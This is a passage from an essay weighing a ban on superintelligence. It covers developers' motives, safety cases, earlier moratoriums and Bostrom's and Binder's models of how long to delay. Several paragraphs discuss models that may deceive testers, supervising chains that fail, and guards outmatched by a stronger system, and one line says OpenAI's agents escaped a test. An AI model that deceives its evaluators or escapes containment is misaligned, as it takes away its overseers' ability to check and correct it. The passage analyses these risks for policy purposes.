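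The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported them, but the United States did not. Michael Kratsios told the council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the president had already dismissed the idea. American companies were asking for rules that their own government refused to write.

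Their requests became more specific in November. Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Casar wants to ban. On 30 November Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Altman's proposal resembles a conditional ban, but it would allow superintelligence from the start and restrict only how far it could exceed people.

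### The charge of self-interest

Developers have commercial reasons to prefer a slower race to a ban. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. Trent argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", because rules that an established company can afford may keep new competitors out. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would take away the product that many investors hope to profit from.

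Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. A self-interested person can also still be right. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but studies of smokers showed that they were wrong. Whether careful developers reduce the risk likewise depends on the terms in the model, not on who benefits from the answer.

Some of Amodei's positions could also be expensive for Anthropic, which fits poorly with the idea that he only wants protection. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants injured people to be able to sue even AI companies that have complied with the law.

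Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a company's claims. Anthropic told the Security Council that it believed it had the best safety record in the industry, but much of the evidence is in its own files. A company's estimate of its own carefulness is also the figure in the model that its founders are most likely to get wrong. Embedded evaluators can help if they can publish what they find, though METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed how much a company may still remove from what is published.

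OpenAI set a more demanding test of its motives in its 2018 charter, when it promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It left the details to be settled case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Many people in the industry now think human-level AI is at least that close, and Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by several measures, but the two companies are still competing.

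## Whether a ban could ever be lifted, and what delay would cost

A conditional ban can end only if somebody can show that its conditions have been met, and Dean Ball thinks nobody could do that for superintelligence. He argued in the debate hosted by Shapira that researchers would first have to build and test "at least big parts of it", which a ban on development would forbid. Legislators could then leave the ban in place forever or license one group to do the banned research. Ball thinks that group would have a dangerous monopoly and might become a "global governmental cartel".

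This helps explain why Ball, to Daniel Kokotajlo's surprise, would have stayed silent about a call for a permanent ban. A ban that lasts "until proven safe", as Ball put it, needs a licensed builder to find out whether superintelligence is safe, and a permanent ban does not. A call for a permanent ban is also easier to read as a moral declaration, like an early call to abolish slavery. The blogger behind thezvi suspects Ball would have objected anyway.

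Ball fears tyranny more than losing to China. He described a future in which a few people control the means of violence, a protected middle class lives off its privileges, and a large underclass has little say. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make that future more likely.

The Statement, however, calls for scientific consensus, which is a weaker standard than "until proven safe." The blogger doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and asks only that the risk be very low. Ball's argument works against that standard only if nobody could persuade most experts, before the system is built, that the risk is low enough.

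### Evidence short of building

Theory can at least rule out some bad plans before anyone builds a superintelligence. Tegmark and three MIT students studied a popular proposal in which people supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which supervises a slightly smarter one, and so on. He told Ball that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. A chain of five steps that each worked 60% of the time would fail about as often. But a calculation covers only the failures that people thought to include, so it is better at showing that a plan is bad than that a plan is safe.

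Tests on weaker models are useful if researchers know how to extrapolate from them. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they built smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction. They then measured the neutrons as they added layers to the full-sized pile, and could predict roughly which layer would start the reaction. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's behaviour changes as it gets smarter, so they can't tell whether a model that looks honest is just too weak to deceive its testers, and whether its successors would deceive them.

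Researchers could also test components such as long-term memory or planning without ever combining them. Such tests would miss dangers that come from the combination. A program that finds security holes is less dangerous than one that also persuades people and pursues a goal for months.

A developer could put all this evidence into a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For current AI, a developer can argue that a model is too weak to do much harm, or that its guards would stop it. Neither argument would work for a system that outperforms the guards at nearly everything. The developer would instead have to show that the system had acceptable aims, which nobody yet knows how to measure reliably.

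Ball is probably right that the best evidence will come late. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once the real system exists, because researchers can then examine it directly and use its abilities to help make it safe. But the Statement would let companies keep building systems short of superintelligence, and experts could learn from each one. Whether they could ever agree that the last step was safe would depend on how large it was.

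They would also need time and money for the research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes between the ability to restrain AI development, progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how risky it is. A ban provides only the first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanders, "Pause to do what?", and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). His question is a good one for any government that would ban superintelligence without funding the work needed to lift the ban.

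### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Tegmark's answer to Ball is that other industries already face this problem, and their regulators ask developers to show that a risk is acceptable, which is less than proof. Ball replied that an aircraft company shows its regulator that many parts and processes meet standards, from the alloy in a turbine blade to the way managers handle risk, but doesn't have to prove that its plane won't crash. Tegmark agreed, but said that these standards serve an overall target, such as the average flying hours between failures, and that companies can choose how to meet it. For example, a drug company that can't show that the lead in its new antibiotic is safe can try removing it.

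Aviation supports both of them. Regulators set a target of about one in a billion flight hours for the worst failures of an airliner's systems. Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If a plane has three independent systems that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

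Multiplying the failure probabilities of three redundant systems understates the risk if the same fault can disable all three. Copies of one AI model probably share many faults, so using three copies to supervise a fourth may add little protection. An airliner also has one main job, so engineers can list most of the ways it could fail. Ball asked what a developer could affirm about the safety of a system that can do almost anything.

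Tegmark would start by requiring only a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he wouldn't support a law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about the outcome of a question that narrow. But Congress couldn't supply the missing method for calculating the answer, even if it limited a regulator to that one question.

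The industries also differ in what a developer may build before approval.

| Technology | What developers can build first | What approval then allows | Who might die if a test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The drug itself | Sale to patients | Trial volunteers |
| Airliner | A flying prototype | Carrying passengers | The test crew |
| Nuclear reactor | Designs and small experiments | Construction | Workers and people nearby |
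| Superintelligence under the Statement | Theory and weaker AI | Development | Possibly everyone |

Drugs and aircraft fit Ball's argument, because companies build them and then find out whether they are safe. Reactors are a better precedent for a ban on development, although the meltdown limit that Tegmark cited is a benchmark for American regulators, not a legal requirement. Even in the nuclear industry, dozens of American reactors were already running when the US government published its first full study of meltdown risk in 1975.

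### Whether one group would have to control the research

Even if Ball is right that some building is necessary, it doesn't follow that one group must do it. According to thezvi, a commentator named Simeon replied that countries ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. For example, countries ban human cloning without a world authority to enforce the bans.

Governments can also license several laboratories. Dozens of laboratories worldwide handle the most dangerous pathogens under national rules. The arrangement for smallpox is closer to what Ball fears, because the World Health Organization's members allow only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the live virus. Neither laboratory has gained much power from keeping it, but a group with a working superintelligence might gain power over everyone.

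A licence could let laboratories in rival countries study parts of a superintelligent system, with each other's inspectors present, but forbid anyone from assembling a working one until the ban ended. More laboratories would reduce the danger of a monopoly but increase the danger of a leak or an accident. The Act avoids a monopoly by licensing nobody. Sanders and Casar would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built.

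Enforcement can concentrate power even without a licensed builder. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, said a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That is an exaggeration as long as training takes thousands of chips, because governments can monitor large data centres without monitoring everyone. It would become more accurate if training could eventually be done on home computers and inspectors had to monitor those too. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban that lasts decades than against one that lasts a few years.

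An unregulated race could also concentrate power. Tegmark said that people such as Sanders fear it would give enormous power to "a tiny clique in San Francisco". The monopoly Ball describes is a good reason to spread control of the research, but it is a reason to have no ban only if the race would leave power more widely spread than a ban would.

### How earlier moratoriums ended

Scientists have lifted at least one moratorium of their own after agreeing on safety rules. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new pathogens. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, then allowed them in 1977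 after a panel of residents recommended safeguards.

Within about three years, biologists reached something close to a scientific consensus and got public consent in one city. But their problem was easier, because they could start with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and every experiment without an accident gave them more evidence.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994, but the ban is still in force. Many member governments now oppose killing whales regardless of how many there are. A ban on superintelligence could also remain in force if scientists became satisfied but the public didn't.

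Bostrom suggests two other reasons why a pause might never end. People may keep putting off a frightening decision. Each new group of leaders may also be fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but it might not if one international body controlled the timing.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries about money instead. The blogger argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment, and that a pause would probably end the wave and make it hard to restart. But investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back when the results improved. Companies would also keep their income from ordinary AI if a ban covered only superintelligence. The argument is stronger against a broad pause on all frontier training.

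A legislature could reduce the risk of endless delay by setting dates when it must review the evidence and vote, but it would still need to say what evidence would be enough to lift the ban. Marcus, for example, would let a pause last until people have "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". That may be easier to achieve than the Statement's conditions, but deciding whether it has been achieved is at least as hard.

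### The people who die waiting

Accelerationists argue that people would die because of the delay even if the ban eventually ended. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, developing it sooner would save many of them. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

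Superintelligence might end extreme poverty, which affects roughly 800 million people, and help governments prevent wars or stop an engineered pandemic. A pause would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI.

A rough comparison shows how much safety a year's delay would have to provide. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

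ΔP × 8 billion > s × 62 million

where ΔP is the reduction in the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and s is the share of yearly deaths that a safe superintelligence would prevent. If it would prevent all of them, the delay has to reduce the risk by at least 0.78 percentage points. If it would prevent half, 0.39 points is enough. It makes little difference if cures take years to reach everybody, because the delay pushes back the whole schedule.

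Suppose the risk is now 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which saves 160 million lives on average and loses at most 62 million. If the risk starts at 5%, the same research lowers it to 4.5% and saves only 40 million, so waiting could lose more lives than it saves. The break-even point is a starting risk of about 8%.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately is then better than never building it if

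(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. Any risk below 97% is acceptable on these assumptions. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

Waiting may be better than either choice, because safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. Roughly speaking, people should keep waiting as long as another year cuts the danger from superintelligence by more than their chance of dying in that year. These are some of his results, as given in an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

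| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research usually makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Some results also depend heavily on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the 14-year wait in the top row becomes 76 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait is 27 years.

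The model also overstates the need to hurry, because its yearly death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, but a constant rate moves many of those deaths earlier. With a death rate close to the real one, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

Bostrom's more detailed version includes the safety windfall. In his main scenarios, once the system is ready, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, then much more slowly. The best policy is often to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it, usually for between a few months and six years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a ban on development would impose the pause too early, before the system is built.

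But Bostrom's pause works only if the finished system is harmless while researchers study it. A superintelligence that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did, might cause the catastrophe during the pause, and the tests Ball has in mind would have the same weakness. In that case, development would have to stop before the system is finished.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his model settles policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could move the work into the military, or let chips and algorithms improve until AI makes a sudden, dangerous jump when the pause ends. He prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead to pause. But when he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on their results. That is close to the idea behind a conditional ban, although he would apply it later.

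### Counting only people now alive

The model leaves out everyone not yet born, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. This greatly favours speed, because it counts extinction only as the deaths of people who would nearly all have died within a century anyway.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers to humanity that build up while people wait. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence carries a 20% risk that research reduces by a tenth each year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years, until the risk from superintelligence was just under 1%. Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of eight months for the same starting risk and rate of reduction. In 2003, Bostrom had reached a conclusion much like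 Binder's, arguing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept larger risks, so sharing safety techniques might not always help. If a technique cut the risk from 30% to 10%, someone who would otherwise have waited might launch.

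In the discussion below the online copy of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might not have survived. The critic added that living people do care about the future, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone still lived a happy life. Another critic objected that a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want for their children and the world.

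Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality, only as part of a more plausible one. He also noted that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. That is true, but people can put their own families first and still refuse to risk everyone's grandchildren. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and has more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

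Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay. This is a serious point against supporters of a ban who are young and comfortable, but the poor would also die in a catastrophe, and they have the least say in whether anyone takes the risk.

### What narrower AI could do in the meantime

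Tegmark replies that a ban on superintelligence needn't stop most of the benefits of AI. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers find drugs, and he expects self-driving cars to save more than a million lives a year. He would rather use controllable tools for 20 years and then get superintelligence safely than rush to build it in three.

A million lives is less than 2% of yearly deaths, so tools would have to do much more than replace drivers. But some of the other deaths could be prevented without superintelligence. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Their families need money, clinics and clean water more than new science. Narrower AI could also speed up the search for drugs, though the trials would still take years.

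A ban would do less harm if medicine could slow aging. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

The reply works better for the Statement than for the Act, which, according to Reason, would ban some tools already in use. The Act's ban is also permanent, so the benefits that only superintelligence could provide would not arrive unless Congress repealed it.

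The benefits a ban would delay might include a cure for ageing, if finding one requires discoveries in many fields that people and narrower tools can't make in time. They would also include an economy in which nobody has to work, better advice on avoiding wars than any diplomat could give, and a defence against somebody else's superintelligence. Nobody knows how much of this could eventually come from narrower AI. A healthy 20-year-old might only have to wait a few more decades, but many people who are now 80 would not live to see any of these benefits.
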